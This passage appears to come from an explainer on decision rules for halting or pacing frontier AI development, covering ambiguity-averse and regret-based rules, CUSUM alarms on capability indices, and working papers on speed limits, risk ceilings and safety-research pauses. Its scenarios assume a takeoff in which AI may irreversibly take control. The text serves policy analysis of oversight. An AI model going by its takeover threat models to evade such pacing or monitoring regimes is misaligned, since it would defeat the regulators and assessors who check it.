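A halt on AI could have an unclear result of this kind. Suppose the loss H from a halt could be anything from 10 to 40, instead of a known 20, and the probability p of danger is still between 20 and 70 percent. Halting now brings the loss H for certain, so its worst expected loss is 40. Waiting brings that loss only if the takeoff is dangerous, and its expected loss is

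4 + p(H + 11)

which is at most 39.7. The rule now waits, although only by a small margin. With a known loss of 20, it halted once the highest credible probability of danger exceeded 51.6 percent. When the loss may be as high as 40, that threshold rises to 70.6 percent.

One side in the debate points out that nobody knows how dangerous a takeoff would be, and the other that nobody knows what a halt would do to the economy or to international rivalry. Under this rule, the first uncertainty favours a halt and the second counts against it. Advocates of a halt can therefore strengthen their case by reducing the second. If they could show that a halt would lose at most 25, the worst expected losses would be 25 for halting and 29.2 for waiting, and the rule would again favour halting.

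Few officials would look only at the worst case. Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, analyse people who take a weighted average of the worst and best expected values. With a known halt loss of 20, the expected loss from waiting in the three-option example ranges from 10.2 to 25.7, so an official would halt if they gave the worst case a weight above 63 percent. In Huang and Yu's own example, an investment decision, more weight on the worst case also leads to earlier stopping. But people who use such an average may later want to depart from their own plan.

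### Plans that survive new evidence

A decision rule is *time-consistent* if it still selects the same plan after evidence arrives that the plan allowed for. Expected value has this property if people update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. A rule that uses a set of priors can lack it, as Riedel shows with a small game.

A marker moves up or down twice. The player may stop at the start for a payoff of, say, 2.5, or after the first move for 3 if it was up and 1 if it was down. A player who continues to the end receives 6 if the two moves were in different directions and nothing otherwise. The chance of an up move is one-third both times under one prior and two-thirds both times under the other.

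As a plan, going to the end looks better than stopping at the start. The two moves differ with probability 4/9 under either prior, so the plan is worth about 2.67. After an up move, however, the worst prior is the one that makes another up move likely, so going on is worth only 2 and the player prefers to stop for 3. After a down move, going on is also worth 2, which beats stopping for 1. Working backwards from these choices, the player values going on at about 2.33 at the start and therefore stops at once.

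The two calculations disagree because the backward one combines a first move from one prior with a second move from the other, a combination that neither prior in the set allows. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the disagreement disappears if the set contains all such combinations, a condition they call *rectangularity*. Using any prior in the set for events up to some date and any other for events after it must produce a prior that is also in the set. Once the missing combinations are added, going to the end is worth only 2 at worst, and the player should stop at the start under both calculations.

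Riedel shows that, for a process with two possible moves at each step, meeting the condition means setting a range for the probability of each next move. The range may depend on what has happened so far, and the decision maker has to allow every combination of values within these ranges. The assessment example meets the condition because it sets one range for the assessment's result and a separate range for the danger after each result.

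Meeting the condition may require officials to consider priors that they do not believe. In the halt-date model, an official might think that the hazard is either low in every month or high in every month. To meet the condition, their set of priors would also have to include ones in which the hazard is low in some months and high in others, depending on events. Such a pattern is conceivable in a takeoff, where one discovery could change the danger, but including it makes the official more cautious than their original beliefs did.

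The official can also accidentally rule out learning. If the hazard could lie anywhere between 1 and 10 percent every month, whatever had happened before, ten safe months would give no more reason to expect an eleventh. The range has to narrow as evidence arrives, and the official has to decide at the outset how much each kind of evidence would narrow it. Doing so would be useful even for people who reject the rest of the theory.

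Huang and Yu point out that rectangularity does not make choices consistent over time when the decision rule is a weighted average of the worst and best cases. They use an older remedy, *consistent planning*, which Robert Strotz proposed in 1955. The decision maker predicts what they will want to do later, treats that as fixed, and chooses the best action now. The method suits governments well because someone else may be deciding next year.

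### Regret over time

Minimax regret can also use a set of priors. In *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008), Takashi Hayashi sets out conditions under which people choose the option whose largest expected regret over the set is smallest. If the probability of danger in the original three-option example is between 20 and 70 percent, the largest expected regret is 16 for halting, 11.7 for waiting and 56 for continuing. Waiting is therefore the best choice under this rule, although halting has the smallest worst-case expected loss over the same set.

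Minimax regret can be inconsistent over time because its choice depends on what other options were available, and options disappear as time passes. Hayashi gives an example in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (2008). An investor holds a stock and must sell it on one of three dates. Its price first rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a fall, it either rises by 11 or falls by a further 9. Under minimax regret, the investor initially plans to hold the stock and sell if the price falls. But once the price has fallen, the same rule leads them to keep holding.

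The investor knew the price might fall, but the first fall still changes the regret of holding. At the outset they could have sold at no loss, so holding through two falls had a regret of 16. After the first fall they can only sell at a loss of 7, so holding through a second fall has a regret of 9. Selling at that point has a regret of 11, because the price might recover to 4 above its starting point.

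In another of Hayashi's examples, a choice reverses without any new information. Rejecting the permanent ban discussed earlier can reverse a decision to halt in the same way. While the ban is an option, minimax regret selects halting over waiting. Suppose a government rejects the ban, intending to halt instead. When it comes to order the halt, the ban is no longer an option, so minimax regret selects waiting, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

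The lottery over halting dates has a similar weakness. With a range of 30 months for the point of no return, the authority had a 22 percent chance of halting immediately and a 29 percent chance of having halted by month 5. If it instead held a new lottery every month, designed for the time remaining, each would carry its own chance of an immediate halt, and the chance of having halted by month 5 would rise to 83 percent. The authority would have to bind itself to a single draw to keep the protection of the original lottery.

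Hayashi proves that no adjustment to the formula can remove the conflict. Choices at different dates can agree completely only if they do not depend on the list of options at all, which rules out minimax regret. He mentions one possible solution, letting people take account of options they used to have, but does not pursue it. A government could do this by keeping the rejected ban in its regret table. It would then follow its plan to halt, but it would be comparing its options with something it can no longer do.

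Consistent planning works here too. In *Stopping with anticipated regret* (2009), Hayashi compares a naive planner, who assumes they will stick to the plan, with a sophisticated one, who works backwards from what they will actually do. A sophisticated government would see that rejecting the ban leads to waiting, so it would compare the ban with waiting from the start. That avoids the surprise but does not produce the halt it originally preferred. A law that rejected the ban and ordered the halt at the same time would produce that halt.

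People's feelings of regret may delay a halt further. *Too Proud to Stop* (Strack and Viefers, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which many subjects were reluctant to stop for less than the best offer they had already passed up. An authority that had missed an early, easy chance to halt might likewise hold out for equally good terms, although the missed chance should not affect its decision now.

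### Detecting a change of pace

So far, the evidence has been an assessment from somebody else. An authority that does its own monitoring of AI progress has to tell a real change from noise. Suppose it checks a capability index every month. The index normally rises 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year, which is close to the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other numbers in this example are invented. When a takeoff begins, the pace doubles to 2.5 points a month.

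A standard tool for this is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. After each monthly gain x, the authority updates a running total S:

new S = max {0, old S + ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]}

Here f₁(x) is how likely the reading would be at the doubled pace, and f₀(x) how likely it would be at the normal one. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals

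(1.25/σ²)(x − 1.875)

The total rises when the gain is above 1.875 points, halfway between the two paces, and falls when the gain is smaller. It never drops below zero, so a long quiet period cannot delay the detection of a later change. When the total reaches a threshold, the authority raises the alarm.

A low threshold gives early alarms but many false ones. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed a way to balance speed against false alarms without a prior. The authority first sets a minimum average time between false alarms. It then looks for the method that meets this limit with the shortest average delay in the worst case, whenever the change comes and however misleading the earlier readings are. Lorden showed that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this criterion when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal.

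If the average time between false alarms is γ months, the delay is approximately

ln γ ÷ [(change in pace)²/(2σ²)]

The term in brackets is the average monthly rise in S after the change. If we allow one false alarm in ten years, γ is 120 and ln γ is about 4.8. If the monthly noise is 1.25 points, S rises by an average of 0.5 a month after the change and the delay is about 10 months. If the noise is 2.5 points, S rises by an average of 0.125 a month and the delay is about 38 months.

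These delays assume a threshold of ln γ, which guarantees the limit on false alarms but is stricter than it needs to be. A well-known correction by David Siegmund gives shorter delays for a threshold tuned to produce exactly one false alarm in ten years. For comparison, assume that the takeoff lasts 18 months from the doubling to the point of no return:

| Monthly noise | Delay, simple formula | Delay, tuned threshold | Time left to halt |
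|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points | 10 months | 6 months | 8 to 12 months |
| 2.5 points | 38 months | 16 months | 2 months at most |

If organising a halt takes nine months, as in the earlier example, the authority might halt in time with the lower noise, but with the higher noise it would be too late unless the authority had prepared the halt in advance.

By the simple formula, allowing one false alarm a year instead of one every ten years only halves the delay, from 10 months to 5 or from 40 to 20. Halving the noise cuts the delay to a quarter. Spending on better measurement may therefore shorten the delay more than tolerating more false alarms would.

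Since preparing is much less disruptive than halting, the authority could also set two thresholds, one for starting preparations and a stricter one for ordering the halt. With noise of 1.25 points, and a first threshold that allowed one false alarm a year, preparations would start about 5 months after the change and the halt would follow about 5 months later.

Albert Shiryaev had already solved a Bayesian version of the problem in the early 1960s. In his version, the authority starts with a probability that the change will come in any given month. After every reading, it updates the probability that the change has happened, and it raises the alarm when that probability is high enough. If the initial probability is right, no other method has a shorter average delay for the same chance of a false alarm.

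The initial probability matters a great deal, though. With the lower noise, after two successive monthly gains of 4 points, the probability that a takeoff has begun is 42 percent if the chance of one beginning in any given month is 2 percent, but only about 7 percent if that chance is 0.2 percent. The CUSUM total is 3.4 in either case, which is enough for an alarm at the tuned threshold of about 3 but not at the strict one of 4.8.

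People who disagree about how likely a takeoff is could therefore still agree on a CUSUM alarm, if they can agree on how many false alarms to tolerate. Their disagreement about probability partly returns here, because someone who thinks a takeoff very unlikely will want false alarms to be rare, but they can at least bargain over a rate that everyone understands.

### How noisy the real indicators are

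METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which gives a rough idea of how noisy progress measurements are. If the earlier pace was 1.25 points a month, the interval implies a recent pace of 1.9 to 3.5 points a month. Twelve independent monthly readings would give an interval that wide if the noise were about 1.4 points a month. Real measurements would then be close to the quieter case in the table, and the simple formula gives a delay of about 13 months.

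That is probably too optimistic. A capability index moves only when somebody tests a better model, so monthly readings are far from independent. An index of released models also lags behind what laboratories have built, so an authority relying on public scores would have to add the wait for a release to the delay.

The choice of method causes a larger difficulty, since it moved METR's estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. With noise of 1.25 points and the strict threshold, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling would behave very differently across this range:

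| Estimated speed-up | Average monthly change in the total | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times | +1.4 | 3 to 4 months |
| 1.9 times | +0.4 | 12 months |
| 1.4 times | −0.1 | No alarm, except by chance |
| 1.1 times | −0.4 | No alarm, except by chance |

Under METR's main estimate, an authority watching since October 2025 would have received its alarm at about the time METR finished its work. Under some of the other estimates, it would still be waiting, and more months of data would not help, because a method that understates progress does so every month. The authority could instead design the total to detect a speed-up of 1.4 times, but by the simple formula, detection would then take about five years.

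Combining four equally good indicators would halve the noise and cut the delay to a quarter if their errors were independent. But most benchmarks test the same models on similar tasks, so their errors tend to be correlated. A different kind of measurement, such as a controlled trial of how much faster researchers work with the newest AI, would reduce the noise more than another benchmark would.

An alarm would show only that the pace had changed, and someone would still have to decide how much to adjust the range for the probability of danger.

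For an official who uses a set of priors, the absence of an alarm may matter more. If their range runs up to 70 percent, they already have enough reason to halt in the original three-option example, and only evidence that lowers the top of the range could give them reason to wait. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence for lowering it when the noise is high. With noise of 2.5 points and the strict threshold, a doubled pace would usually go a full year without setting off the alarm.

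## Worst-case models of pacing AI

An authority that is unsure whether to halt AI development could slow it instead, which supporters call *pacing*. A few economists have asked what a pacing rule can guarantee in the worst case. Each of their models treats one or two things as deeply uncertain, such as what a developer knows or how much safety research achieves, and takes the rest as given.

### Four proposals

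In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support the development of tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters published a week later, describes four options:

- A temporary pause, in which companies stop improving their most capable models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
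- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes.
- A lag on the models used for research, so that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- A risk ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate.

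The group suggests starting with the first option, a temporary halt, because it is simple to enforce, and then working towards the risk ceiling, which would be ideal if governments could run it well. But the ceiling depends on the assessors' judgement, so companies would press them to report low figures, and a government could use it against a company it disliked.

The publication requirement in the second option addresses another problem. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. If companies have to publish the results, they have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, since their competitors would benefit too. The drawback is that companies may also keep their best code out of the safety experiments.

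The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offers the numbers only as an illustration. The group supposes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. A risk ceiling might reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies over 18 months, this is roughly 1 percent per company per month. If the takeoff instead lasted 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 percent. The group notes that even 1 percent is high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

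How long one country can pace alone depends on how quickly its rivals would catch up. The group estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It says the government could require pacing today with little setup, though some versions might need approval from Congress.

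The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a conditional version, in which resources would shift away from the dangerous activities, for example towards wider use of AI, once the automation of AI research crosses a threshold.

### A developer with private information

A regulator usually knows less about a technology than its developer. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator who doesn't even know what the developer might learn. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the regulator and the developer initially assign the same probability to harm. The developer then learns privately as it decides how far to take the technology, and it cannot undo what it has done. At any probability of harm, it wants to take the technology at least as far as the regulator would like, for instance because other people would bear most of the damage.

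The regulator can set a tax that depends on how far development goes. It looks for the tax schedule that gives the best result when the developer's learning takes the most damaging course possible:

max over tax schedules of [min over learning processes of E(benefit to society + tax)]

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed tax combined with a hard quota achieves this. The developer pays the tax once and may then develop freely up to the quota. U(l) is the developer's expected gain from developing up to level *l*, and V(l) is everyone else's, both calculated using the starting probability. The quota is the level that maximises U(l) + V(l). The tax equals U at that level, so a developer that expects to learn nothing is just willing to take part.

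As an invented example, suppose development has three stages. If the technology is beneficial, each stage is worth 10 to the developer and 10 to everyone else. If it is harmful, everyone else loses 40 in the first stage, 70 in the second and 190 in the third, and the developer loses a tenth as much in each.

| Stage | Everyone else gains on average if the chance of harm is below | The developer gains on average if it is below |
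|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 71% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 34% |

If the starting probability of harm is 10 percent, the quota comes after the second stage and the tax is 16.9. The developer will stop at the quota unless it learns something alarming enough to make it stop earlier. If it does stop earlier, everyone else gains too, because the developer tolerates more danger than they do. The developer's learning can therefore only improve on the result the regulator expected at the start.

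A tax on each stage could spoil this. If the second stage had a tax of 9, a developer that put the chance of harm at 8 percent would stop, even though everyone else would gain on average if it continued.

The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 15 percent after the second stage would want to continue, even though the third stage would then have an expected loss of 20 for everyone else. A developer with good reason to put the chance at 1 percent would also want to continue, and everyone would gain if it did. The regulator can't tell the two apart, so the quota stops both.

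Under many other rules, including a steady tax without a quota, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. In that case, the developer learns nothing for a while, and then the absence of any disaster makes it just optimistic enough to continue. Learning can naturally follow this pattern when a technology's harms are rare and extreme. For example, an AI company could take each uneventful release as a sign of safety, even if only much more capable models would cause a catastrophe.

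The result also holds if the regulator doesn't know what the developer stands to gain or how hard it is to learn about the danger. But the quota gives up benefits whenever the technology turns out to be safe. A regulator that is also learning can adjust the quota, but only in response to its own beliefs, not the developer's assurances. Expert staff are therefore valuable even under a worst-case rule.

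### Adaptive speed limits

In that first model, people learn about the technology mainly by developing it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also includes learning by waiting, since side effects may take time to appear. Developing the technology to learn about it risks irreversible harm, while waiting postpones the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator from either kind of learning, and it cares relatively more about gains than about harms.

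An *adaptive speed limit* sets the highest level that the technology may reach by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. To find the limit, the regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. That path maximises

E[V(ℓ₁) + βV(ℓ₂) + β²V(ℓ₃) + …]

where ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the levels at successive dates, V is society's payoff in each period, and β is a discount factor below 1. The levels can stay the same or rise but can never fall. The developer is free to move more slowly than this path, without tax or penalty, but may not move faster.

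For example, suppose a system could run for two months and nobody can withdraw it after deployment. Society gains 10 a month if the system is safe and loses 40 a month if it is harmful, and the regulator puts the chance of harm at 15 percent. These numbers are again invented, and the example ignores discounting. Deploying now has an expected value of 2.5 a month, or 5 in total. If a month of study would show whether the system is safe, waiting has an expected value of 8.5, because society would then deploy only a safe system. The limit therefore forbids deployment in the first month and allows it in the second if the study finds the system safe. If people could learn about the harm only by deploying the system, waiting would gain nothing, and the regulator should allow deployment at once.

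The first theorem in the 2026 paper states that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer learns and however strongly it favours development. The developer may know nothing more than the regulator, and then the regulator can do no better than steer development directly. So no rule can guarantee more than the value of the regulator's own best plan.

The speed limit guarantees at least that value. A developer that goes as fast as the limit allows follows the regulator's plan exactly. A slower developer is responding to what it has learned or expects to learn, and wants to be able to stay at a lower level if the news is bad. Society cares more about avoiding harm than the developer does, so it gains at least as much from that caution as the developer.

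The second theorem shows that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule among those with the best guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace later. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the outset. For instance, a regulator might combine the limit with payments that reward a developer for moving up towards it. Later, the regulator would do better to flatten those payments, so that a developer with doubts had more reason to stop early. The adaptive speed limit thus has an advantage over minimax regret, which can lead a government to abandon its own plan.

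The worst case in these theorems covers the developer's knowledge and preferences but not the danger itself, because the regulator finds the limit by maximising expected value with its own probability of harm. In the two-month example, a regulator who put the chance of harm at 10 percent instead of 15 would allow deployment immediately, for an expected value of 10 against 9 from waiting. Each regulator could correctly claim that its limit had the best worst-case guarantee. People who disagree about the odds of a dangerous takeoff would therefore disagree about the speed limit too. The theorems assume a single starting probability that both sides share, so they don't cover a regulator who uses the worst of several priors.

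Extra time may also let people make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as long as this is no easier at larger scales. The regulator would then need to know how quickly the technology was likely to become safe.

### Risk from standing still and risk from advancing

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this effect as unknown and asks whether a regulator can still guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for each stage of AI development. The deadline limits how many months late a stage may arrive, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

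Gan divides the hazard into two parts, following a distinction that Bostrom drew in 2014. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises and not on how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion:

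hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S)

Unless people use the extra time to make AI safer, slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged and increases the total state hazard. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the existing models keep running. The halt-date model left out this continuing hazard, since in that model the danger ended when the halt began.

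In Gan's main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. A laboratory starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

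Gan derives the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This implies that a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He calls this the *fitted* productivity and expresses other values as multiples of it, so a productivity of 0.5 means that research produces half as much knowledge per month.

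### The minimum learning time

The ceiling in the scenario is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety research, the last model in the takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (This is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At 2.82 a month, a catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average.) Safety research therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, which requires

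S ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05

There is also a limit to how fast safety knowledge can grow. Putting all computing power into safety research multiplies the usual safety share by 20, but because of diminishing returns it speeds up learning only 2.74 times. At the fitted productivity, S can then grow by at most 0.236 a month. If *a* is the productivity relative to the fitted value, the takeoff must last at least

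T ≥ 4.05/(0.236a) ≈ 17.2/a months

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Both promises can hold only if 17.2/a is at most 30, so productivity, a, must be at least 0.57 times the fitted value. Below that, no rule for pausing or slowing down can keep both. If productivity could be arbitrarily low, the regulator could not guarantee any ceiling below 2.82 within the deadline.

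This calculation is generous because it devotes all computing power to safety for the whole 30 months, leaving none for development. Gan therefore also looks for a workable plan. In *learn-then-replay*, the laboratory halts capability research for 12 months and devotes everything to safety. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

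This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is above 0.57 mainly because the last step to a stronger model is as dangerous as running that model, which doubles the hazard that safety research has to offset. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any plan would work.

If productivity is 0.69, half the fitted value, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. With the same productivity and underlying hazards, a full-speed takeoff would end in catastrophe about 94 percent of the time. At the fitted productivity, the risk is 2 percent under learn-then-replay and 75 percent at full speed.

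Customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a plan with 7.5 months of learning and a five-year loss of 4.1 percent. At the fitted productivity, that plan's risk would be 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore make a guarantee more credible and reduce the loss it requires.

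The ceiling alone protects less than these risk figures suggest. A laboratory that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the takeoff. A government that cared mainly about total risk could cap the cumulative hazard instead.

Like maximin, a guarantee of this kind depends entirely on the lowest productivity that the regulator can't rule out. The fitted value is based on one group's guess about the effect of a safety regime, so it would be hard to show that the true value is no more than 31 percent lower. The plan also depends on early safety work staying useful for later models. If half of that knowledge were lost over the takeoff, learn-then-replay would need a productivity of 1.07, which is higher than the fitted value.

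### When to pause

A month's pause adds safety knowledge that protects the rest of the takeoff, but it also adds a month of danger from the current model. For a short pause, Gan writes the hazard saved per month as

mA − w

where *m* is the monthly growth in safety knowledge, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. As capability rises, *w* increases and there is less hazard ahead to reduce. At the usual safety share, a short pause stops paying after month 15.9 of the 18. If the laboratory moves its capability research budget into safety during the pause, the limit is month 16.7.

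A later pause could still be better if stronger models made safety research more productive, as Bostrom assumes when he recommends pausing late. Gan tests this for a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety:

| Productivity of safety research during the takeoff | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
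|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripling the productivity of safety research is not enough to justify waiting, because an early pause protects more of the takeoff. Delay helps noticeably only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, pausing at once leaves the risk only about 3 percentage points higher than pausing in the best month. With a 36-month takeoff, the difference grows to about 6 points. A regulator who didn't know which of these four cases was true would therefore lose little by pausing at the start. Bostrom's scenarios include much larger jumps in productivity, which could favour a later pause more strongly.

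The pause with the lowest total risk may still break the ceiling. With constant productivity and no loss of knowledge, a pause at the start would have to last 17.2 months to keep the final models below the ceiling, but the deadline allows only 12. Learn-then-replay succeeds because it continues intensive safety research after development resumes. If the ceiling were about three times as high, a 12-month pause could keep both promises under the assumptions in the last row, but only if it started between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would produce too little lasting knowledge, and a later one would begin after the hazard had passed the ceiling.

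### How the four proposals compare

Gan also compares versions of the AI Futures Project's rules, each adjusted to delay development by at most a year. He rescales the hazards so that a full-speed takeoff always has a 75 percent risk. The remaining risk is:

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of the fitted productivity | Productivity triples during the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 60% | 12% |
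| Pause, with freed compute used for safety | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Pause, with all compute used for customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 56% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 99% | 10% |

The risk ceiling, which the AI Futures Project considers ideal, has both the best and the worst result in the table. In Gan's version, it slows the laboratory only when the hazard reaches the ceiling, which happens late in the takeoff. The AI Futures Project prefers slowing down late because the danger is greatest then and more capable AI can help with safety research. If that research becomes much more productive, slowing down late works very well. But if the research is weak, the laboratory spends the extra months operating dangerous models and learns little.

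These results depend partly on how the laboratory complies with the ceiling. Learn-then-replay also respects the ceiling in the main scenario, and at the fitted productivity it leaves a risk of 2 percent instead of 65 percent. A regulator could therefore combine a ceiling with a requirement that the laboratory do safety research early, before the hazard is high.

If safety research is less productive than expected, minimum compute shares keep development on schedule but with more risk than planned, whereas a fixed ceiling on the monthly hazard delays development. Under Gan's version of the ceiling, development would be 25 months late if safety research were half as productive as the fitted estimate, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive. A government that feared a rival more than a catastrophe might therefore prefer minimum compute shares.

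If safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points and the lag on research models would raise it by 16.8, because both prolong exposure to dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that the danger of each step does not increase with speed. If it does, a pause could raise the risk, as Bostrom warns.

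### What the guarantees assume

The papers by Koh and Sanguanmoo and by Gan are all working papers, and Gan's, which came out only in November, appears to have no published replies. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of it himself. The bound on learning time is simple enough to verify by hand, but the timing results and the comparison of rules depend much more on the simulations.

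Gan's numbers also come largely from one group's judgements. He notes that other forecasters give much lower risks, such as the medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent instead of 75 and the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion, to about 0.4 percent a month for the three companies together, the thresholds would still be 0.57 and 0.69. With a 36-month takeoff, the thresholds would fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers would lose 43 percent of five-year services under learn-then-replay.

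All three models assume that the developer obeys the rule. Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard accurately, although no accepted method exists.

The rival in Gan's model sets the 12-month deadline and never reacts to the leader. A real rival might speed up when it saw the leader pause, which would shorten the time available, or slow down as well, which would lengthen it. Assuming the same ceiling, the minimum productivity for any rule would rise from 0.57 to about 0.72 if the leader could delay for only six months, and fall to about 0.41 if it could delay for 24. An agreement that made a rival slow down too could therefore strengthen the guarantee as much as a large improvement in safety research would.
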